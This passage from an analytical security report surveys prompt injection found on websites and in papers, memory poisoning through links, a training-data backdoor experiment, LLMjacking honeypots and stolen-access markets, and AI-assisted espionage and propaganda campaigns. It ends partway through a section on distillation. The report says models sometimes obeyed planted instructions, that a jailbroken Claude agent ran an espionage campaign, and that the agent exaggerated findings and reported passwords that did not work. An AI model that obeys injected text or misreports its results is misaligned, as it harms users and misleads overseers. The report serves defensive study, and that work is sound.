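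Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and protection as defensive, but the same sites often do both. The collection covers 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 of them must have carried both disruptive and protective instructions. Much of the disruption therefore probably comes from site owners who want to stop AI companies from copying their pages. A typical disruptive instruction is to list random numbers instead of continuing the current task.

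The authorship of the text supports the same conclusion. In the Common Crawl part of the collection, site operators had placed 81 per cent of the instructions on their own sites. Another 18 per cent were in material such as job advertisements that others had posted on a platform, and fewer than 2 per cent came from comments and similar contributions. Strangers rarely slipped instructions into someone else's website, though this is a common scenario in security warnings. Many of the instructions were also copies. A single template, which asks the system to repeat a fixed phrase endlessly, appeared on 1,018 hosts. It seems more likely to have spread through shared software or a popular recipe than to have been invented separately on each host.

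To test the instructions, the researchers gave 100 of them to 13 models, each in four page formats, and asked for a summary of the page. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. Small open models followed it in 4.2 per cent of runs and closed commercial models in 0.6 per cent. The rate for small open models was 8 per cent when they received the page as plain text, which lacks the formatting codes that show a line is hidden. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still obeyed it. The models only had to write a summary, so the test didn't measure what an agent with access to email would do.

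### What Google and Unit 42 found

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) uses the same archive, which has monthly editions of 2 to 3 billion pages. Its researchers searched for common phrases, used Google's Gemini model to sort the results and checked the remaining cases by hand. They mostly found harmless pranks, requests to include useful context in summaries, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away, including one that sent them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of instructions tried to steal data, and several would have deleted the files on a user's computer if an agent had obeyed them. Google thought those unlikely to succeed and saw little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

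Malicious instructions increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be a dozen pages or thousands. Two measurements three months apart are also weak evidence of a trend.

*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a more serious threat and describes planted instructions as "actively weaponized". In its data, 28.6 per cent of cases were meant only to produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe for flan, but 14.2 per cent were meant to destroy data. By comparison, only about 1 per cent of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected were meant to make a system run harmful commands. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, and its data come from its own security monitoring, which probably picks up more malicious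 sites than a general archive does.

Unit 42 published no total either, and it puts attempts to get past AI content checks at 9.5 per cent in the text but 5.5 per cent in a chart. Its severity ratings measure what would happen if an attack succeeded, so a joke telling an AI system to delete its database counts as "critical". Google and Unit 42 therefore differ partly in how they label what they found. Both found deletion requests on websites, but Google judged how likely the requests were to work.

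### Attempts at fraud

Some planted text is plainly criminal. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page selling "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. This is evasion as well as prompt injection, because the seller wanted a filter to misclassify a scam. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed ad-checking system. Other pages contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account or to recommend an imitation of a betting site.

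Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler found. In one, criminals built false documentation for a software library and pushed it up the search rankings. On the page, they told AI coding agents that they could fix an error only by buying a $3 licence key, payable to the criminals' cryptocurrency wallet. An agent might well have permission to spend $3 without asking. The criminals also used the site to try to cheat human programmers, so they were extending an existing kind of fraud to AI agents and would have lost little if no agent paid.

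### Hidden messages to AI reviewers

In mid-2025, readers noticed that scientists had also planted instructions, in the form of hidden text addressed to AI reviewers in some papers on the preprint server arXiv. The text was often in white or microscopic letters. An audit that July found 18 such papers, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026). *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) sorts the messages by type. Ten were requests for a positive review, in some cases with no mention of weaknesses. Three were instructions to recommend acceptance, and others combined requests or listed strengths to praise.

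Hidden instructions can work only if a reviewer gives the paper to a chatbot, and even then the benefit is uncertain. When *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the messages, the model still listed weaknesses, and it rated the paper highly with or without the hidden text. But other controlled studies summarised in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* found that hidden instructions raised ratings in several AI review systems. In one study, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised scores by an average of 0.45 points. Such rewriting leaves no hidden text for an audit to find, so the count of 18 may be a poor guide to how many authors write with an AI reviewer in mind.

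### Companies that plant praise for themselves

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own chatbot with a request already typed in. In 2026 Microsoft reported that some companies had added a second request, telling the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. If the chatbot stores this in its memory, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button. This is memory poisoning through a misleading link. The text arrives as the user's own request, so the chatbot has even less reason to distrust it than a line in a web page.

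Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in links sent by email. The companies were real businesses in finance, health, law and other fields, and one sold security products. A marketing department needs no technical skill to try it, because there are free tools for making the buttons, advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft counted requests but did not report how many people clicked or how many chatbots then gave different advice. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported methods no longer worked on Copilot. Still, these companies had a clear commercial motive and used their own names, which suggests that they saw this as advertising and did not expect to be punished for it.

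### Poisoned training data

Text that gets into a model's training data could affect everyone who uses the model. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on how much text an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents in which a rare phrase came just before gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish when someone used the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

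A hundred poisoned documents did not reliably create the backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant instead, a model's size gives it little protection against poisoning.

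The experiment showed that planted documents can make a model produce gibberish, but not that they can cause serious harm. The models were far smaller than leading commercial ones, and gibberish is a simpler behaviour to plant than a subtle bias or a security flaw in code. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past a developer's data filters, and later training might weaken the effect.

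The most discussed real attempt is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites seemed to have few human readers, so the non-profit suggested that they might be aimed at search engines and the programs that collect training data for AI.

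Researchers disagree about whether this changed what chatbots told people. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their replies. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Only 5 per cent of the replies repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites, mainly on obscure topics that reliable outlets had covered little.

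The two tests used different questions and different chatbots, so the gap between 33 and 5 per cent doesn't mean that either is wrong. NewsGuard measured how chatbots handle claims already known to come from the network, so its result is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would meet them. When a chatbot links to a Pravda page, it has usually found it by searching the web, which requires no change to its training data. There is strong evidence that the network published material on a mass scale, but only weak evidence that this altered any model through training.

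### Pranks, advertising, research and crime

Most of the planted instructions on the open web are deterrents or pranks, which are hard to tell apart. A request for random numbers could come from a site owner who is angry about copying or from one who finds the request funny. Advertising and self-promotion come next, at about a tenth of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected. The instructions planted by the companies in Microsoft's report and those in the 18 papers belong in the same group. Outright theft is rare, with 13 attempts to extract secrets or hidden instructions among 15,387. At least one attempt at data theft that Google found was a website author's experiment, so not every such attempt is criminal. The share planted for research is unknown, because a test page looks like an attack unless its author says it is a test.

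These figures may undercount criminals, who have reason to put instructions in private emails, which no public archive contains, or on pages that show them only to AI visitors and look ordinary to everyone else. The web counts are therefore better evidence about site owners than about criminals.

Google expects attacks to increase because AI systems "are much more capable, increasing their value as targets", and because attackers can now automate their work. The first reason is plausible, since by Google's account older systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably even when an attacker controlled them. But the people who plant instructions on the web show little sign of choosing between models. Of the 7,887 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in the headers that servers send with web pages, only 38 were in fields named after ChatGPT or OpenAI. Most were in fields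 addressed to AI in general, so they would reach weak and strong systems alike.

People who plant instructions seem to consider what a system is for. They mostly addressed requests for secrets to customer-service agents, which may have access to company data, and copyright notices to the programs that collect web pages. This suggests that they care more about what a system is for and what it is connected to than about the model's ability.

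Much of the planted text is also older than the latest agents. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had copied around October 2024, 66 per cent already contained a planted instruction, so the more capable systems of 2025 can't have prompted those instructions. But the comparison doesn't show how fast the practice is growing, because the researchers traced only pages that still had instructions in October 2025 and missed any whose owners had removed them.

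## Decoy servers and the trade in stolen access

Unlike people who plant instructions to change how someone else's AI system behaves, attackers in LLMjacking usually want the system to work normally while its owner pays. They look for leaked account keys and AI servers without a password, and researchers can watch them search by setting up a fake server.

### How a decoy produces evidence

Many organisations run open-weight models on their own machines with Ollama, a free program that has no built-in password protection. If the owner connects it to the internet without adding any, a stranger can list, query or delete the models. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) cites a count of about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries.

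A honeypot imitates such a server. When a visitor asks which models are available, it returns an invented list. When the visitor asks a question, it returns a prepared answer and records the time, the text and the internet address the request came from. Usually there is no real model behind it. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) argues that a real model would cost money to run and would give visitors something to abuse. But a careful visitor can detect the decoy by asking a question that needs reasoning, or by noticing that it answers faster than any real model could.

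A honeypot has no legitimate users, so even a polite question sent to one is informative. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* lists the most common messages to one set of decoys. The top two were "Hi", which appeared 32,716 times, and a question about the number of U.S. states, which appeared 27,778 times. The senders of the question were presumably testing the server. A sensible answer shows that a working model is behind the address, and its wording may reveal which model. The question is also unlikely to alarm the server's owner.

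Some visitors are harmless. The search engines Shodan and Censys contact every server they can find, and security researchers do the same on a smaller scale. Nobody can tell from a single request for a model list whether the visitor is a researcher or a thief.

### The Ollure study

Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis built a decoy Ollama server called Ollure for *OllamaDrama* (2026), the most detailed public study of this kind. They ran four copies for 84 days from 29 June 2026, two in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. At each site, one copy gave fixed replies, while the other remembered what a visitor had done and could do simple sums. To seem real, the decoys waited two or three seconds before answering a question, and almost a minute longer if the visitor had switched to another model.

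The four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses:

| What the visitor asked for | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the server, its models and its software version | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Output from a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| A change to the models on the server | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Most of the requests for output were tests. More than half were arithmetic problems, such as seven times eight, and many others told the model to repeat a number, reverse a string of letters or return a greeting. Only 51 asked for code. Elzer and colleagues classed 19 prompts, about one in 3,000, as toxic, including requests for instructions on making illegal drugs.

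Nearly all the attempts to change the models were download requests, and they came from just 45 addresses. In 2,232 of them, the model name looked like a test, often the name of a model that obviously didn't exist, so the sender probably wanted to see whether the server would accept a command from a stranger. A smaller number were plainly hostile. Some visitors used the download function to try to reach password files and cloud credentials, and others tried to install software for mining cryptocurrency. In 27 requests, the sender tried to make a model beg its users for Bitcoin. Someone else tried to create a chatbot called Drakonchik, or "Little Dragon", with instructions to recruit students to a "sovereign" AI research group.

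Information requests make up a large share of the total mostly because scanning takes little effort. A program can request model lists from thousands of servers, repeat the requests every few minutes and probe only a few of the servers further. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the study's total, while a typical address sent two or three.

A thief has to find out what a server offers before using it, and canned replies give little reason to stay, so it would be wrong to conclude that four-fifths of the visitors were harmless. For the same reason, the 19 toxic prompts are weak evidence about what people do once they have a working model. They suggest, though, that few people search the internet for open servers to type forbidden questions straight away.

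### Why the counts differ so much

Several other groups ran decoys in 2025 and 2026. HIVE-AI, by Yáñez and Tobón, imitated five AI services at one site, and Elzer and colleagues summarise its results. Cohen and Fogel's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026) reports on decoys run by their employer, the security firm Pillar Security. Lenhard's *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (2026) describes 14 decoys that the fraud-detection company Vectoral set up in late October. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* discusses one researcher's fake server, which Shodan found within three hours.

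| Source | Length | Recorded | Addresses | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elzer and colleagues (Ollure) | 84 days | 290,887 requests | 2,793 | 3,463 |
| HIVE-AI | 20 days | 16,682 requests | 1,229 | 834 |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini (InferD) | 8 weeks | 24,192 requests | 2,342 | 432 |
| Cohen and Fogel | 40 days | 35,000 sessions | Not given | 875 |
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | Not given | Not given |
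| Lenhard | 4 weeks | 426,832 requests | 11,312 | 15,244 |
| Kaspersky | 1 month | Over 113,000 requests | Thousands | About 3,800 |

These totals can't be ranked, even with the last column, because some count sessions and others count requests, and a session can contain many requests. The studies also differ in what they include. Only 23 per cent of the requests in Kaspersky's account were aimed at AI, and the rest were the ordinary probing that any new server receives.

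Ollure shows most clearly that a decoy's location and behaviour also affect how many requests it receives. The fixed-reply decoy in Frankfurt received 156,169 requests, while the same software on the university network received 47,134. The more lifelike decoy at the university received only 20,465. Yet the number of visiting addresses was almost the same for both types, with 1,799 for the two fixed-reply decoys together and 1,859 for the two lifelike ones. A few persistent programs can multiply the number of requests without adding visitors.

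GreyNoise's total depends even more on a few senders. Two addresses produced 80,469 of its 91,403 sessions in 11 days. Cohen and Fogel connect one of these addresses to the marketplace behind Operation Bizarre Bazaar, so adding the two companies' figures together would count some of the same operator's activity twice.

Only some of the 35,000 sessions came from that marketplace. By late January 2026, 60 per cent of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect AI models to files, databases and other tools. The company reported 40 days of recording, but the session total and its average of 972 attacks a day fit 36 days better.

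Shares of requests are more consistent than totals. Information requests made up 79 per cent of the traffic in Ollure and roughly three quarters in Lenhard's network. But the share of addresses that ever sent a request for a model to generate something was only about 6 per cent in Lenhard's network, compared with at least 36 per cent in Ollure. Lenhard's decoys may have attracted more general scanners, or the population of scanners may have changed between summer and autumn. Decoys provide good evidence that automated searches for open AI servers are constant, but they are a poor guide to how many people are behind the searches or whether that number is growing.

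### From a stolen key to a paying customer

Stolen access often passes through several hands before anyone uses it. The business has four stages:

1. *Finding.* Thieves collect account keys from hacked servers and from code that programmers have published without removing the keys. Open servers are easier to find, because Shodan and Censys list them.
2. *Checking.* A program tests which models each key or server can reach, and how much it can use.
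3. *Pooling.* The seller puts the working keys behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives customers' requests and passes each one on through one of the keys. Customers never see the keys, so they can't steal them in turn.
4. *Selling.* Customers pay for access to the proxy, usually at far below the official price.

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), published by the cloud security company Sysdig in May 2024, introduced the term. It described thieves who had taken cloud credentials from a server with an unpatched flaw. Their software could check keys for ten AI services. It sent a deliberately faulty request, and the type of error returned showed whether the account could use the model. The model did not run, so the check added nothing to the victim's bill. The thieves also checked whether the account logged prompts, because a log would expose what they or their customers were doing.

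In Operation Bizarre Bazaar, the checks on Pillar's decoys came on average two to eight hours after public scanning activity. Cohen and Fogel traced them to a marketplace that claimed to offer access to more than 30 AI providers through a single connection. It charged 40 to 60 per cent less than the official price, advertised on the chat services Discord and Telegram, and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. The checks came from the marketplace's own block of internet addresses, which is fairly strong evidence of a connection. The evidence that the marketplace also did the original scanning is weaker, and Cohen and Fogel allow that it may only have read public scan results.

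Another seller charged $30 for 30 days, according to Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025). That proxy's status page showed that customers had sent 132,651 prompts in about four and a half days, which would have cost between roughly $4,800 and $10,800 a day at official prices. The seller would have needed thousands of subscribers paying $1 a day to cover that cost, but 18 people were using the proxy when Sysdig looked, so such a business makes sense only if someone else pays for the models.

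Some discounted access comes from sources other than stolen keys. Lenhard describes a "relay market" that resells American models at a steep discount, using accounts registered in bulk as well as stolen access. Sysdig found that some of the keys behind role-playing chatbots had been bought or came from free trials. A customer who sees only a low price and a web address can't easily tell whether the access was stolen. Some customers may want the access for distillation attacks. Sellers compete to add new models soon after release.

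Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) reports that there is now demand on underground markets specifically for AI model credentials. Thieves who once treated AI access as an extra when they stole cloud accounts may now be looking for it from the start.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

A lawsuit gives a rare view of the people in this trade. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had used stolen customer keys to get into its Azure OpenAI Service. In February 2025 it named four of them, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

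Microsoft described three roles. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users generated the content. The group allegedly collected keys that customers had exposed publicly, altered what the service would allow, and resold access with instructions for producing forbidden material, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Sysdig noted that the complaint named OpenAI's image generator DALL-E.

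This scheme combined LLMjacking with jailbreaking. People who make such images through a personal account risk losing the account and being identified, so a stolen key would have appealed to them because it links the activity to the victim in the provider's records. Microsoft won a court order to seize a website central to the operation, and it reported that members of the group then began blaming one another online. These remain Microsoft's allegations, but the case provides names, details of the tools and a court file, none of which decoy studies can provide.

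### What the victim pays

Sysdig's best-known estimate is that a victim could lose $46,080 a day. Brucato calculated it for Claude 2, an Anthropic model available through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and output costs more than input. Claude 2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $24 per million output tokens, an average of $16. An account could process at most 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, and Brucato assumed that the thief would use four regions without stopping:

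0.5 million tokens × $16 = $8 a minute

$8 × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the figure to over $100,000 a day for the newer Claude 3 Opus, two to three times the earlier figure, without showing the calculation. At the average Opus price Sysdig later used, $45 per million tokens, the same limits give $22.50 a minute in each region and $129,600 a day in total, which fits the claim.

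Both figures are worst cases, because they assume a thief who uses the full allowance day and night and an owner who doesn't notice. The proxy that sold access for $30 a month offers a more realistic comparison. Its counter showed $21,868 of use, but it had priced every token as input. Sysdig recalculated the total with average prices and got $49,596, including $38,952 for Opus. The true figure is probably between the two. In a long chat, the software resends the earlier conversation with each new message, so there is usually much more input than output. One victim probably bore most of the cost, because the Opus use went through Amazon and the proxy listed only one Amazon key.

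Real bills can exceed the calculated worst case, which is $1,920 an hour for Claude 2 and $5,400 for Opus. In its review of the year, Sysdig (2024) mentioned a victim who had to pay $30,000 for three hours of use, or $10,000 an hour. Some accounts evidently have higher limits, or give thieves several expensive models to use at once. Google reported bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reported that a business can run up $100,000 in minutes.

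The security company CrowdStrike counts cost harvesting separately from LLMjacking, according to Business Standard (2026). The victim's invoice may look the same in both cases, so a large bill doesn't prove that the thief wanted to hurt the victim.

### Attacks on gateways

A company that uses several AI providers often installs a gateway, a program that receives requests from all the company's applications and forwards each to the right model. The gateway holds the keys to every provider, so one break-in can be worth more than many separate thefts. Attackers targeted flaws in LiteLLM, a popular gateway, throughout 2026.

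Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded 601 requests to their imitation of LiteLLM, all from three addresses. Each carried a program written to search the server for keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and many other services. A second version appeared three days after the first and could search more kinds of cloud system, so somebody was improving the program. The decoy ran neither version. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports two further campaigns against LiteLLM decoys, one with nearly 600 attack requests in six weeks and one with almost 3,000 attempts. Sekoia, another security company, watched an attacker steal the credentials on a decoy server for building AI agents and then try to misuse its agent.

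Attackers have also hijacked real gateways. In August, Microsoft researchers Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, described attackers who exploited LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials, kept their access and mined cryptocurrency. A month earlier, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked*, had reported cryptocurrency mining through gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock. Miners need processors, however capable the model on the server is. Counts of "attacks on AI" that include these cases therefore partly measure the hijacking of servers to mine cryptocurrency, which is older than AI gateways.

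Other attackers use the stolen model to carry out further attacks. In October, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reported that a decoy run by the security company Symantec had captured the full instructions of an attack agent. The operators had mistaken the decoy for a real model and asked it to run their operation. The instructions were to scan for targets, steal passwords and install mining software for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. They also included a jailbreak that presented reading secret files as normal programming work. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests in all, mostly searches for models, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for configuration files.

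Clark described a similar tool that used an open Ollama server in June 2026. Its author was still developing it, and all its targets were on private practice networks, so Clark left open whether the author had a legitimate purpose. Taking the server's computing power was illegal either way. Both operators had practical reasons to use other people's models. An agent that makes hundreds of requests per attack is expensive to run, and a provider that noticed the attacks would close the account.

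### What scanners and buyers want

Hammouchi and Lenzini found that most requests to decoys named small or medium-sized open models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and suggested that the visitors wanted cheap capacity more than the strongest models. They cautioned that a decoy that imitates Ollama attracts programs that expect the models people usually run on Ollama. The requests may therefore reflect the choice of decoy as well as what visitors are looking for.

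Ollure's figures have the same weakness. About 82 per cent of requests to its main text-generation function named standard open models, but the decoys advertised models of that kind, and visitors who have read the list will naturally pick from it. Download requests are more revealing because visitors can ask for models the server may not have. Excluding tests and attempts to reach files or other addresses, about half of these requests were for standard models. A third were for "abliterated" models, which someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Most of the rest were for larger models that Ollama reaches through the cloud, potentially at the owner's expense. Only 45 addresses sent download requests, so a few individuals could account for the whole pattern.

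The two busiest addresses that GreyNoise recorded tried the names of at least 73 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, apparently to find a badly configured proxy that would give free access to a paid service. The attacker Clark described asked an Ollama server for three commercial models that it couldn't have had. All three dated from 2024, so the attacker wasn't looking only for the latest models. Whoever wrote the tool probably designed it for paid services, then pointed it at a free server without changing the model names.

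Paying customers are more selective than scanners. On the $30 proxy, Claude 3 Opus made up 39 per cent of tokens, GPT-4o 31 per cent and other Claude models 27 per cent. Customers hardly used older and cheaper models, as one would expect under a flat fee. This is some of the better evidence that demand for stolen access favours strong models. But Opus was no longer the strongest model by early 2025, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which was better at difficult problems, made up only 0.2 per cent of tokens. Few of the stolen keys may have given access to o1, or customers may have cared more about how well a model wrote than how well it reasoned.

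How customers used stolen access supports that second explanation. About 95 per cent of the prompts that Sysdig examined from stolen cloud accounts in 2024 involved role-play, most of it sexual. One student, at a Russian university that sanctions had cut off from the service, wanted help with a project about a timetable chatbot, and another user wanted a perfect score in a puzzle. Sysdig could read these prompts only when the thieves hadn't checked for logging, so more careful criminals are probably missing from the sample.

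In Ollure, 172 system prompts told the model to pose as a stronger one, either Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2, both from Chinese developers. Elzer and colleagues treat this as a kind of role-playing attack, but it could also be a sign of fraud. A reseller could charge for a strong model, send the customer's questions to a free, weaker one, and use the hidden instruction to make it claim to be the strong model if asked. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* shows that part of this arrangement exists. In August 2026, a decoy that somebody had added to a service offering "free" AI models received a real user's programming session, including file listings and earlier messages.

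The 172 prompts could have more ordinary explanations. A scanner may have been testing whether the server obeyed system prompts at all, or a program set up for Kimi or GLM may have inserted the same text whatever model it reached. If resellers had been sending real customers to Ollure, its logs should have contained plenty of real programming work, especially since Kimi K2.7 Code is a programming model, but the 51 coding prompts were mostly trivial exercises, such as reversing a string. At most, then, the senders were probably trying out servers for a fraud they had not yet begun there.

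## What AI companies report about misuse and copying of their models

A decoy server records strangers looking for an AI model, but it rarely shows what they would do with one. The companies that run the models can see much more, including what an account asked over weeks or months, how its owner paid and which internet addresses it used. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish selections from these records as threat reports. These reports contain much of the public evidence on how hackers, propagandists and rival developers use AI systems, but outsiders can check only a small part of it.

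### How providers find attackers

Providers run classifiers over requests and replies to flag signs of misuse, such as a request for ransomware. A single flagged request seldom proves that the user is malicious, because professional security testers ask many of the same questions as criminals. Some attackers exploit this. APT31, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, posed as a security researcher when it used Google's Gemini, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

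OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. Its investigators search for accounts that share a payment method, send synchronised requests or connect from related addresses. They also exchange tips with other AI companies, cloud providers and governments.

Some attackers reveal their methods in what they ask a model to do. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that had ChatGPT polish internal work reports, and those reports showed how the users were trying to avoid detection. Attackers who wrote such reports by hand would be harder to catch. So would attackers who divided the work between several companies' models, because each company would see only part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers do sometimes use different models at different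 stages.

The companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. In most of the hacking cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack. The misuse was less dramatic in a larger set of banned accounts that Anthropic published in June.

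### A year of banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it against MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The average of about 17 observations per account is close to the median of 16 different techniques, so an observation seems to mean that an account used a technique at least once, and the total isn't a count of attacks.

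Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the shorter version of the analysis, reports that 560 of the accounts (67.3 per cent) used Claude to write malware or for similar preparation. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already broken into. The rest may have used other tools for lateral movement, or may never have reached that stage.

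Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second.

Better detection may have contributed to this increase, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Claude also improved during the year, and because the score includes the model's contribution, a more capable model could raise attackers' scores even if they were no more skilled or numerous than before. The increase is therefore some evidence that AI was giving attackers more help, but not that it was attracting more of them. Guru and colleagues write that the number of such attackers is growing, but a change in shares can't establish that.

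The sample has other limits. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to match against the catalogue, and they don't say how many others Anthropic banned. Eighty per cent of the chosen accounts were used to misuse Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Attackers may prefer it, but a long programming session also leaves more detail than a short chat, so its users were probably more likely to enter the sample. The account also doesn't always belong to the attacker. In September, Anthropic reported that a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters had spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an AI key stolen from a victim.

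The telecommunications company Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches, but this isn't independent confirmation, because the data came from Anthropic.

### Espionage with an AI agent

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the campaign that made AI agents a prominent security concern, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source tools for testing network security and let it run them. To get past Claude's safeguards, the group presented the work as defensive testing by a security company.

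The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. By Anthropic's account, a small number of the attempts succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the group had to check its results.

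Guru and colleagues gave this campaign the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. In their view, it stood out because the agent linked many stages of an attack with little human help. There is little outside evidence for the campaign. Anthropic named no victims and published no internet addresses or file signatures that other defenders could have looked for in their own records.

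A Russian case in Anthropic's September report has better support. Anthropic linked the attackers to Midnight Blizzard, a known espionage group, and found that they used AI to write phishing emails, sort stolen data and rebuild their malware whenever a security product detected it. The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. They also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests. Microsoft had described that method in a July report, which supports the hotel part of the account but not Anthropic's estimate of how much AI helped.

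In late 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw hackers working for North Korea, Iran, China and Russia use Gemini to research targets, write phishing messages and fix code, but reported that none had gained an ability that fundamentally changed the threat. Google could sometimes connect the misuse to a later attack. One unidentified group used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts.

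### Two influence operations

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign. The Russians ran a front organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center's local employees did genuine research and apparently did not know who they were working for.

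ChatGPT seems to have had a supporting role. The operators mostly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, though they also used it to make fake leaked documents, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to produce campaign material.

OpenAI nevertheless placed the operation in Category 5 on a six-level scale of how far a campaign spreads, the highest rating it had given to any operation it disrupted. According to The Record, no operation in OpenAI's 2024 report scored above 2. The higher rating doesn't show that AI has made propaganda more effective, because people did so much of the work. Some of the evidence of success also came from the operators' own reports to superiors, which they had reason to exaggerate. But some of their false claims spread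 far enough that officials publicly denied them.

The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). About a dozen outlets published or republished the articles. The same operators' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention, so getting articles published seems to have worked better than posting in bulk. Anyone can check that the articles exist, but the evidence linking them to Iran comes mainly from OpenAI's records.

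### How a distillation attack works

The hackers and propagandists in these cases used AI systems against other people. Google saw no state hacking groups directly attack its most advanced models in 2025, but it frequently saw private companies and researchers around the world try to copy what its models can do.

Published accounts of these distillation attacks, in which a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher", describe roughly five steps:

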